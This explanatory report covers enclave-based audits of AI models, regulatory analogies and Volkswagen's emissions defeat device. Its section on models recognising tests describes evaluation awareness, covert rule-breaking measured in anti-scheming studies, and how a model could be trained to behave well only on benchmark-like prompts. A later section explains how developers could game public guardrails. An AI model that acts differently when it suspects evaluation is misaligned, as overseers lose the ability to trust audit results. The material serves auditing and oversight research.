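A public log may make some repetition unnecessary. After a flaw becomes known, the main fear is that somebody has used it to extract a signing key and forge a backdated certificate. If a log with independent witnesses recorded the certificate before the flaw was public, nobody who learned of the flaw after that could have forged it. Someone who knew about the flaw earlier and kept quiet still could have.

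New firmware also can't protect secrets that have already leaked. Zhou and colleagues designed dstack on the assumption that some enclaves will be compromised, so it can replace its master key. The old and new keys both work for a time while applications re-encrypt their data, and then the service destroys the old key. This protects data created later, but it does little for a model's weights, which don't change. An attacker with the old key and an earlier copy of the encrypted weights can still decrypt them. After a serious breach, a developer can't make its weights secret again, although an auditor can write new questions.

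### How regulators approve changes to software

Regulators of voting machines, slot machines, cars and medical devices have had to decide which software changes need a new approval. None of them uses enclaves, but they have tried most of the same rules.

The US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, has some of the strictest rules on changing approved code. After the tests, an accredited laboratory compiles the reviewed source code itself, in a step called a trusted build, and records the hashes so that local officials can check their machines. The manufacturer must submit every later change, however small. If a laboratory and the commission agree that a change is too minor to affect how the system works, it can avoid a full new round of tests. Since 2019, this exemption has covered some software changes.

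Strict approval requirements have encouraged election offices to keep old software. In July 2019, six months before Microsoft was due to end free security updates for Windows 7, the Associated Press reported that the vast majority of American election jurisdictions used Windows 7 or an older operating system. An audit that makes every update difficult will probably end up with outdated libraries too.

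Nevada's rules for slot machines require approval for a modification but not for a conversion, which switches a machine from one approved configuration to another. The parties to an audit could allow similar switches by reviewing several versions of the code at the start, for example with short and long time limits, and approving all their hashes. The signed result would have to show which version ran. Otherwise, a developer could choose the version with the most favorable result without disclosing the choice.

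Nevada's experience also shows that the approver may cheat. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer whose job at the state's Gaming Control Board was to look for flaws in slot machine software, rigged machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. No single employee of an auditor should therefore control its approval key.

Carmakers have more freedom to update their software. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, certified for three years at a time. For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything that the authorities approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval. If not, it can send the update to cars without asking the authorities. This is practical for companies that update millions of vehicles, but the manufacturer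 makes the first judgement and has an interest in the answer. An auditor shouldn't let a developer decide alone which changes to its inference engine are relevant to the score.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has perhaps the most useful model for AI audits. Manufacturers of medical devices that use machine learning often want to retrain the software after approval. Since December 2022, the law has allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

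A developer and an auditor could write a plan for later updates when they first agree on the code. The plan might let the auditor remove up to 2 percent of its questions if they are faulty, or update a library that has a published vulnerability. For any change to the scoring code, it could require the old and new versions of the harness to mark the same saved answers from an open-weight model. If the change fixes a problem with blank choices, for example, only questions with blank choices should get different marks. This test would catch many mistakes, but it would miss a branch that runs only for the developer's own model. The plan can therefore replace joint approval for corrections to the questions, but not for changes to the program.

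## Volkswagen's defeat devices and the limits of checking software

For about six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Regulators call this a defeat device. The same program ran during the test and on the road, so a check of which program was running would have found nothing wrong.

### What the tests measured

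American and European regulators certified cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The driver follows a fixed speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The American FTP-75 profile imitates a city trip of 17.77 kilometres with frequent stops, and takes 1,877 seconds. Europe used a different profile, the NEDC. Both are public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers therefore also know exactly what their cars must do.

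The evidence against Volkswagen came from a study that was not designed to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The centre drove three diesel cars around California in 2013 with measuring equipment on board, on an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

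*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported test results for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. It identified the cars only by letter, and their makes became public later.

| Car | On the road | On the dynamometer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
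| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines couldn't explain the difference, because the researchers began the road tests with warm ones. They also found no fault codes in any of the cars. On a separate trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, the Passat averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches of highway with cruise control on, so a test of only that kind of driving would have made the car look clean.

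Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anybody of cheating, and warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars.

### From the report to the admission

After the report came out in May 2014, the California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall that December. California retested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The two agencies then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the results. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California officials that the cars had a defeat device.

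The EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced it the same day and named four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Automotive Fleet put the number at about 482,000 cars. A second notice in November covered larger engines. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, which emitted up to 40 times the limit with the smaller engines and up to nine times with the larger ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

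In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, on top of earlier settlements worth billions.

The courts are still dealing with the case. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. In August 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a manufacturer cannot escape liability for an unlawful defeat device merely because the authorities approved the vehicle or the device.

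### How the software recognised a test

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the best public account of the software. All the cars involved had an engine computer made by Bosch. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of its code; carmakers adapted the code to each model by setting constants. The researchers worked from compiled firmware and from Bosch documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

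The software worked by elimination:

1. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test might be under way if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start below an altitude of about 2,000 metres would qualify.
2. It then tracked the distance travelled against the time elapsed and compared this with several pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular test could have covered by that moment.
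3. If the car strayed outside one pair of curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to its dirtier road settings.

Suppose a pair of curves allows a distance of 5 to 7 kilometres after ten minutes. A driver who averages 100 kilometres an hour has covered almost 17 kilometres by then, which is outside that range. A commuter in slow traffic might stay between the curves for a while, and the engine would run cleanly during that time.

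It was safer for Volkswagen to have the software assume a test by default, because running dirty in the laboratory could have lost the company the approval, while running cleanly on an ordinary trip did it little harm.

Bosch's documentation called the result of this check the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. It affected two parts of the engine software in 2005 and up to ten by 2009. One of these controlled how much exhaust the engine recirculated. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000.

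Volkswagen refined the check while California was investigating. Four firmware images for the Passat, apparently from December 2014, could also rule out some of the test cycles if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, which a test on rollers doesn't require. Some of the curves in these images were so loose (one pair fitted ten different test cycles) that many ordinary trips would have counted as tests without the extra check.

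To find the device in other cars, the researchers wrote CurveDiff, a program that needs only the compiled firmware. It looks for places where the software reads two curves at the same moment and compares both results with the same distance. It then extracts the curves and checks whether a published test cycle fits between them.

The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images and successfully analysed 924, typically in under two minutes each. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 images, and in 333 of these at least one pair of curves was active.

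CurveDiff looks for only one kind of defeat device. In the Fiat 500X, the researchers found a simpler one by reading the documentation and firmware themselves. It cleaned the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time a standard test is usually over. (Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, and had not acknowledged this device when the paper appeared.)

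### Why the regulators missed it

Regulators measured exhaust under test cycles that Volkswagen knew in advance, and they did not read the software. American law required the company to disclose any feature that reduced emission controls in normal driving, but Volkswagen did not disclose its defeat device.

An earlier case had given some warning that a carmaker might use a defeat device. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Emissions tests at the time were run with the air conditioning off. General Motors was fined $11 million and had to recall the cars.

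A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, said in a news release from UC San Diego.

### Whether outsiders could read the code

Independent researchers risked breaking the law if they examined the software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted software, even in a car they own. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would let owners, or people acting for them, bypass the locks to research a vehicle's security or safety.

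The EPA opposed the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office lists a letter from the agency dated July 17, 2015, two months before the notice to Volkswagen. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop* quotes the agency's concern that exemptions would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act". Manufacturers also argued that owners with access to the code would violate emissions laws. After the scandal broke, EFF replied that the copyright law had shielded Volkswagen's code from independent watchdogs.

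The EPA's concern was reasonable, because some owners do modify their engines in ways that increase pollution. But the documents Contag and colleagues used came from these same owners. In October 2015, the Librarian of Congress granted exemptions for research and repair, most of which took effect a year later.

An earlier exemption might not have exposed Volkswagen. The proposal covered research on security and safety, and it's not obvious that emissions cheating falls under either. Enthusiasts already had the Bosch documents, but apparently none had publicly explained what the acoustic condition did. In an AI audit, the contract can settle the legal question by explicitly permitting the auditor to analyse the code, but someone still has to know what to look for.

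### Which links would have caught it

Suppose every Volkswagen had contained an enclave, and the regulators had applied the whole chain of checks to the engine software.

| Link | What it would have established | Would it have exposed the device? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed source | How the acoustic condition worked | Possibly, if the reviewers also saw Volkswagen's curves |
| Built image | The firmware came from the reviewed source and settings | No |
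| Measured launch | The car started that firmware | No |
| Signed report | A genuine engine computer reported it | No |
| Released secrets | Nobody outside the regulator saw the driving profile before the test | It could have, but the regulators published the profile |
| Result bound to code and model | The result belonged to that firmware | No |
| Normal driving (outside the chain) | Emissions were far above the limit | Yes |

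Comparing hashes would not have exposed the defeat device, because the test car and the customer's car could run the same program, which contained both ways of running the engine. The comparison would only catch a manufacturer that installed different software in test cars than in customers' cars.

Source review had a real chance of exposing the defeat device, but it would not have been easy. The diagram of the acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document, under a name that suggests engine noise. A reviewer would have had to ask why a noise setting depends on the distance travelled. The most incriminating evidence was the curves, which were settings supplied by Volkswagen and not part of the code. A reviewer who read only Bosch's code would have seen a general way of comparing a trip with some curves, and could not have known that the curves followed FTP-75.

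The fifth link is the most interesting for AI audits, because secrecy would have worked well against this device. If the regulators had used a new driving profile for each test, the car would probably have gone outside every pair of curves and switched to its road settings on the rollers. Secrecy would not have worked against Fiat's timer, which relied only on tests being short.

Driving the cars normally caught Volkswagen, but the kind of driving mattered as much as the location. A car driven to the FTP-75 profile on an empty, straight road would also have had clean exhaust. Road tests also couldn't show why the emissions were high. Volkswagen explained that only after 16 months and a threat to withhold approval.

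### Models that recognise a test

In an enclave audit, the harness corresponds to the dynamometer and the model to the car. Attestation can prove that the harness gave the model the agreed questions and counted the answers correctly, but the model may still have detected the test and behaved better than it does for customers.

A developer could deliberately train a model to do this, for instance by rewarding refusals only when a dangerous request looks like a benchmark question. The result would be harder to find than Volkswagen's device. The hash of the weights would match and the inference code could be clean, but the behaviour would be spread across billions of weights, with no table of curves to extract.

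A model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models mention in their written reasoning that somebody may be evaluating them. During one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

The study also found evidence that this awareness changes behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, which reduced the rate of covert actions in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But when they altered the model's reasoning, it took fewer covert actions if it was aware of being evaluated and more if it was unaware. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

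By 2026 this was interfering with audits. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that Apollo Research tested early versions of the model and found that they very often mentioned being evaluated. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic later used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and reported that Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview seemed to suspect a test more often than they said so.

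The main purpose of an enclave audit is to keep the questions secret. This prevents the developer from training the model on them, just as a secret driving profile would have made Volkswagen's curves useless. But the model still has to read the questions, and if they look artificial, it may recognise them as a test without having seen them before, much as Fiat's timer exploited the typical length of tests.

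ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious software settings through vehicle tests, without access to the code. An auditor could similarly compare the enclave results with the model's behaviour in normal use.

Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of 400 dangerous requests in the enclave. The auditor then sends 100 comparable requests through ordinary customer accounts, worded the way a customer would write them, and the model refuses only 80 percent. The standard error of the difference is

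√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 percentage points. A gap of 15 points is more than three times as large, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could be test recognition, a difference in wording or safety filters, or a different model behind the commercial service. As with Volkswagen, the auditor would need some leverage to get an explanation. The developer can also read the 100 requests, so the auditor can't use them as secret questions again.

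The auditor would need to do more than send the same artificial questions through a customer account. The model may still detect them, just as a car's software could detect the FTP-75 test cycle when the car is driven through it on an empty road.

Looking for test recognition inside the model is a closer equivalent of CurveDiff. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. An auditor could run this kind of experiment in an enclave if the developer let it read and change the model's activations. But suppressing a pattern may affect more than the model's awareness of tests, so a change in behaviour is harder to interpret than a curve that fits FTP-75.

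### Attested guardrails and dishonest developers

A developer can also use a genuine attestation report to make a dangerous product look safe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that an AI agent's answer went through a particular guardrail, a program that checks requests, answers or actions for safety problems. The enclave loads a public program containing the guardrail, and this program then loads the developer's secret agent. With each answer, the user can get a signed report that includes the public program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer.

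The researchers tried modifying the guardrail's code, the report and the answer, and verification detected every change. Generating answers and running the guardrail took 25 to 38 percent longer with an enclave than without one.

However, the researchers warn that the proof shows only that the guardrail ran, and that nobody should advertise it as proof of safety. Users can check the guardrail only if its code is public, so a malicious developer can test a copy until they find a way to get harmful answers past it. In the researchers' example, an agent that reports financial news gives users false advice along with a valid proof.

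The guardrail can also fail without an attack. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms.

The secret agent, which loads after the launch measurement, might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the developer. This prevents that kind of bypass, but the developer can still write prompts designed to fool the guardrail.

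They also recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers consider good. That would help against careless developers and make attacks harder. But a better guardrail would also have to be public, so a determined developer could still practise against it. An auditor should therefore test the agent and the guardrail together, with questions the developer has not seen.

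## Enclave audits run so far

As far as published accounts show, the 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the only project that has put two organisations' real secrets into the same enclave to evaluate an AI model. Most of the other trials used public models or public questions, so a failed check would have harmed nobody. But some of them tested verification steps that the Gemini project left out.

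### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed an enclave audit with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, instead of one of its own models. The institute contributed five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

Each organisation kept its asset on its own cluster of servers. The enclave ran on a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with AMD's SEV-SNP on the processor and an H100 GPU. Microsoft's attestation service checked the processor's report, and NVIDIA's checked the GPU's. Trask and colleagues, who described the trial that year, point out that anyone could run such a service, though the parties would still have to trust whoever ran it.

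The joint call lasted 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transfer and execution took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. A real model would take longer to transfer. At one gigabyte per second, 700 gigabytes of weights would take almost 12 minutes.

The published account doesn't give a score or mention a signed record that ties the result to the model and the code. A score for GPT-2 on five rows would not have meant much. The trial's log was only for the participants. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would probably not accept for a secret model.

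Participants asked for a simpler summary of the technical checks, like the padlock that browsers have shown for a secure connection. This is still the long-term goal in the 2026 paper on the Gemini pilot. A padlock could easily mislead people, because the one in browsers means only that the connection is encrypted, and a dishonest website can have one too. In an audit, it would mean only that the approved program ran, whether or not the program was any good.

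### Tying the deployed model to its audit

An audit is of little use to customers if the developer can test one model and sell another. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed three protocols that let a customer check that the model being sold is the one that was audited. In each, the enclave starts from a public image, and the parties encrypt their data with the public key in the enclave's attestation report.

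1. PREPARE makes a smaller version of the model. The developer sends in the full weights, and the enclave rounds them to fewer bits and returns the result in encrypted form. It signs the hashes of both versions and publishes the signed report in a transparency log.
2. ATTESTABLEAUDIT runs the test. The developer sends in the smaller model, and the auditor sends in its code and questions. The code runs in a sandbox and produces a single aggregated result, which the enclave publishes with a report covering the hashes of the model and the audit.
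3. INFERENCE serves customers. A new enclave downloads the two earlier reports and includes them in its own. It hashes the weights that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in those reports. Each customer gets an answer along with a signed report that covers the hash of the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

Suppose the full weights have the hash 5e20, the smaller version 91c7, and the auditor's code and questions d04a. The three protocols then produce these statements:

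| Protocol | What the enclave signs |
| --- | --- |
| PREPARE | 91c7 is a compressed version of 5e20 |
| ATTESTABLEAUDIT | 91c7 gave toxic answers to 2.4 percent of the prompts in d04a |
| INFERENCE | 5e20, whose compressed version got that result, gave this answer to this prompt |

A customer who receives a harmful answer can show the last statement to a regulator, and the developer can't claim that some other model produced the answer. The protocol also catches honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version of a model after the audit.

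The compression is the weakest point, because PREPARE proves that 91c7 came from 5e20 but not that the two behave alike. In the researchers' tests, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent. The compressed model also had a different context size, which may explain part of the gap. If the test had been about dangerous knowledge, the compressed model would have looked safer than the one customers use. With a GPU enclave, the parties can and should skip PREPARE for any model that fits.

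The paper is also inconsistent about what the chip signs. In the text, the audit report covers the result, but the pseudocode leaves the result out of the signed data and publishes it separately. Anyone who followed the pseudocode literally could attach a different result to a genuine report. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their listings omit some details a real system would need, such as protection against replays.

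In this design, the auditor shares its code and questions only with a regulator, so the developer never reads the harness. The developer therefore has to rely on the sandbox and on the single result being small. Stating a maximum size for that result in the agreement would be safer.

INFERENCE helps only customers whose software checks the signed reports. It starts a fresh enclave for each session so that nothing from one customer's prompts remains for the next. In the prototype, copying a model into an enclave took up to two minutes, a long wait before a first answer. Matching weights also don't rule out a model that recognises the audit and behaves differently during it.

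### What the Cambridge prototype cost

The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic answers), and a set of news articles to summarise. They repeated the tests on ordinary processors and on a GPU running the uncompressed model.

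| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues write that their enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core machine ($2.61 / $0.12). The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12).

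Most of the difference comes from running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU, which accounts for the factor of 21.7 and has nothing to do with security. The enclave then multiplies the price by 2.2, mainly because it needs a machine twice the size, with half the cores left for the host. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10 percent slower.

A small audit of a thousand 500-token answers would cost $29 in the enclave and 60 cents on the GPU, both trivial compared with the cost of code review. The three days it would take in the enclave are a bigger nuisance. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version with a protected GPU might have an overhead as low as five times. Later GPU measurements, described above, were much better, with throughput losses of less than 40 percent.

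The prototype shows that an enclave can run ordinary safety benchmarks, but 500 prompts are too few to show that compression leaves safety unchanged. The toxicity rates of 2.4 and 2.6 percent differ by one answer, 12 versus 13, and the margin of error on each is more than one percentage point.

The parties also have to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which report to believe. This makes the score harder to forge, but it also increases the risk that the weights and questions are stolen, because every machine receives them and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

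### The Gemini evaluations

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first with questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own questions about content harmful in a Singaporean context.

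Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time an enclave had protected one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark from each other. An MLCommons project had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in a Google enclave. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash Lite, which was the lightest model in a series already over a year old, but its weights and the benchmark questions were both secret.

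The evaluation ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with Intel's TDX and one H100 GPU. It used Confidential Space, Google's service for organisations that want to combine data without showing it to each other. Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave, where its own server program ran the model. Other programs reached that server through Unix domain sockets, which carry data only between programs on the same machine.

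AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, so no model had processed them before. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The companies that wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the questions widely even within its own working groups.

Publishing the machine type revealed a little about the model's size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so unless Google kept part of the model elsewhere, the model has at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Revealing this may be harmless for an old, lightweight model, but *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) notes that developers can regard even the size of their weights as highly sensitive.

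Google DeepMind's announcement refers readers to the technical paper for the findings, but the paper doesn't report how many questions AVERI asked, how long the run took or how Gemini scored. The project therefore demonstrates a procedure, but the public learns nothing new from it about Gemini's safety.

AVERI's staff graded the answers outside the enclave, so no attestation report could have covered the score, and an outsider would have to trust AVERI's grading. The enclave could have signed the answers together with hashes of the weights and questions, but the paper doesn't say that it did. AVERI could make its grading easier to check by publishing a hash of the answers before grading them, which would let someone else grade exactly the same answers later.

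### What the evaluators took on trust

The same paper describes how an enclave evaluation should work and then admits that the pilot fell short of this in three ways.

| | The design | The pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Each party can read the other's code, or confirm that the hidden parts call only permitted operations | Some of Google's inference code was neither open to inspection nor covered by the allowlist |
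| Builds | Anyone can rebuild every layer above the chip maker's firmware and get the same measurement | Nobody outside Google can reproduce the operating-system images, because the builds need private signing keys |
| Verification | Each party checks the attestation report itself, without a central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |

The code problem arose because Gemini uses proprietary components. To avoid them, Google would have had to make the model run using only layers from open-source libraries, which the team decided was too much engineering for the project. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted the overall set-up, but the paper doesn't explain why or say whether Singapore's institute was also warned. Staff from both organisations co-wrote the paper, including its list of shortcomings.

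The build problem is less serious than it sounds, because Google publishes the source of the operating system and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. The parties could probably go further by having the maker publish its signatures as inputs to the build, as described earlier. The verification problem may be the easiest to fix, because TDX reports trace back to Intel. If Google passed on the raw report, the evaluators could check it themselves.

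All three gaps involve parts that Google controlled, and Google also owned the building. The gaps hardly affect the protection of Google's weights, but they weaken the protection of the evaluators' questions. A determined Google could have tried to take the questions with hidden code, an altered image or a false verification result. OpenMined states that Google was unable to see the prompts and responses, and Isaac and colleagues write that the parties can cryptographically verify this. Both claims are too strong given what the technical paper concedes.

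The pilot made an accidental leak much less likely, since a leak would have required somebody at Google to tamper with the system on purpose. Trask and colleagues present protection against accidents as one of the main benefits, and the pilot protected against them better than a contract would have.

They next propose to spread a model over many machines with H100 or B200 GPUs, since frontier models no longer fit on one. This adds all the checks between machines discussed earlier. It may also create new leaks, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model, as the 2024 trial's report warned.

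### Reusable workflows

The Cambridge team had to design separate protocols for preparing, auditing and deploying a model. *Cove*, a 2026 framework, instead offers building blocks that several parties can combine into different audits, so they don't have to establish trust from scratch each time.

The Cambridge protocols combine attested steps by matching hashes. One enclave might build the developer's inference engine, a second compress the weights and a third run the evaluation. Each enclave signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the next accepts an input only if its hash matches a signed output from an approved program. The parties can then review a step once and use it in many audits. But one bad step, such as a builder with an infected compiler, undermines every step that follows.

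*Cove* shows how to express three kinds of audit in this way. The simplest is "capability-attested inference", which seems to have much the same purpose as the Cambridge INFERENCE protocol. The others are a confidential benchmark and "bilateral capability verification", in which, judging by the name, two parties check each other's models. The demonstration covers only the benchmark and runs on Intel's TDX through dstack. The code is open source.

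Another proposal from 2026, the "auditor in a box", would audit a company's records instead of its model. An open-source language model runs in an enclave and answers agreed questions about private data, for instance whether a company used personal data in training. Both parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, the code, the prompts and the permitted output, which can be a single yes or no. A working prototype has run only example plans.

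Since the language model is public, the company can practise on its own copy until it finds a way to fool the model. The proposal's appeals process partly addresses this. A company that thinks an accusation is wrong can submit more evidence inside the enclave, and a public record lists every rejected appeal, so repeated attempts to find a loophole would be visible. The model also can't assess records that nobody gives it, so a human evaluator with wide access to the company would have to return regularly to check that the enclave still receives the real data.

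### Demonstrations by vendors

Two other demonstrations come from accounts by companies that promote their own software, so their claims need more caution.

McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work with the enclave-hosting company Tinfoil, describe a test that the think tank Pour Demain ran on Tinfoil's platform. The model was GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200 GPUs. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations while the model runs.

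According to the post, protection made this 33 to 38 percent slower. A breakdown attributes 33.4 percent to GLM-5.1, and the higher figure appears to come from another model that the post doesn't name. The breakdown also gives times for that second model:

| Set-up | Unprotected | Protected | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary inference | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Bundled commands off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
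| Bundled commands off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The inference engine normally sends the GPU its commands in bundles, but vllm-lens can't read activations while a bundle runs, so it turns bundling off. Encryption then delays every command again, but turning off bundling slowed the model much more than encryption did. Even without any protection, the model ran about three and a half times slower with bundling off. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest, as future work, recording activations from only a few layers and keeping bundling on for the rest, which could avoid most of the slowdown.

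The test shows that an auditor can study the internals of a very large model in an enclave at a bearable speed. It doesn't show that a developer would agree to this, since the weights were public. The H200s, which are Hopper GPUs, also didn't encrypt the traffic between them.

The other account, *ManaTEE* by Sun and Choi, comes from TikTok and describes an open-source framework that runs a public evaluation program, lm-evaluation-harness, on a secret model in an enclave. The enclave signs the results together with a nonce and hashes of the model and the evaluation script. Sun and Choi name no model and report no scores, speeds or costs.

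ManaTEE protects only the developer's secret, because the benchmarks are usually public and both parties know the script. The list of hashes doesn't include the questions, so unless the script fixes them, someone could change them without changing any hash on the list. A malicious script could also hide parts of the model's weights in the results it writes, though Sun and Choi claim that such a script can't steal the model.

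### The trials compared

The table shows what the published accounts of each trial claim about each link in the chain. In most cases, nobody outside the project has confirmed these claims. "Not reported" means the account doesn't mention the link, and a dash means the abstract of *Cove* doesn't cover it.

| Trial | Code reviewed by both | Rebuilt independently | Processor attested | GPU attested | Result bound to model and code | Publicly logged |
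| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2024 | Yes | Not reported | Yes, through Microsoft's service | Yes, through NVIDIA's service | Not reported | No, participants only |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2025 | No, the auditor shares its code only with a regulator | Possible by design, but no outside rebuild reported | Yes | No GPU in the enclave | Yes, though the pseudocode omits the result | Part of the protocol |
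| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 2026 | Partly | No | Yes, through Google's services | NVIDIA's attestation software installed, but no result reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Cove*, 2026 | — | — | Yes | — | — | — |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 (vendor account) | Not reported | Not reported | The platform offers it, but no check reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| ManaTEE, undated (vendor account) | Both agree on the script | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Yes, but the questions are not listed | Not reported |
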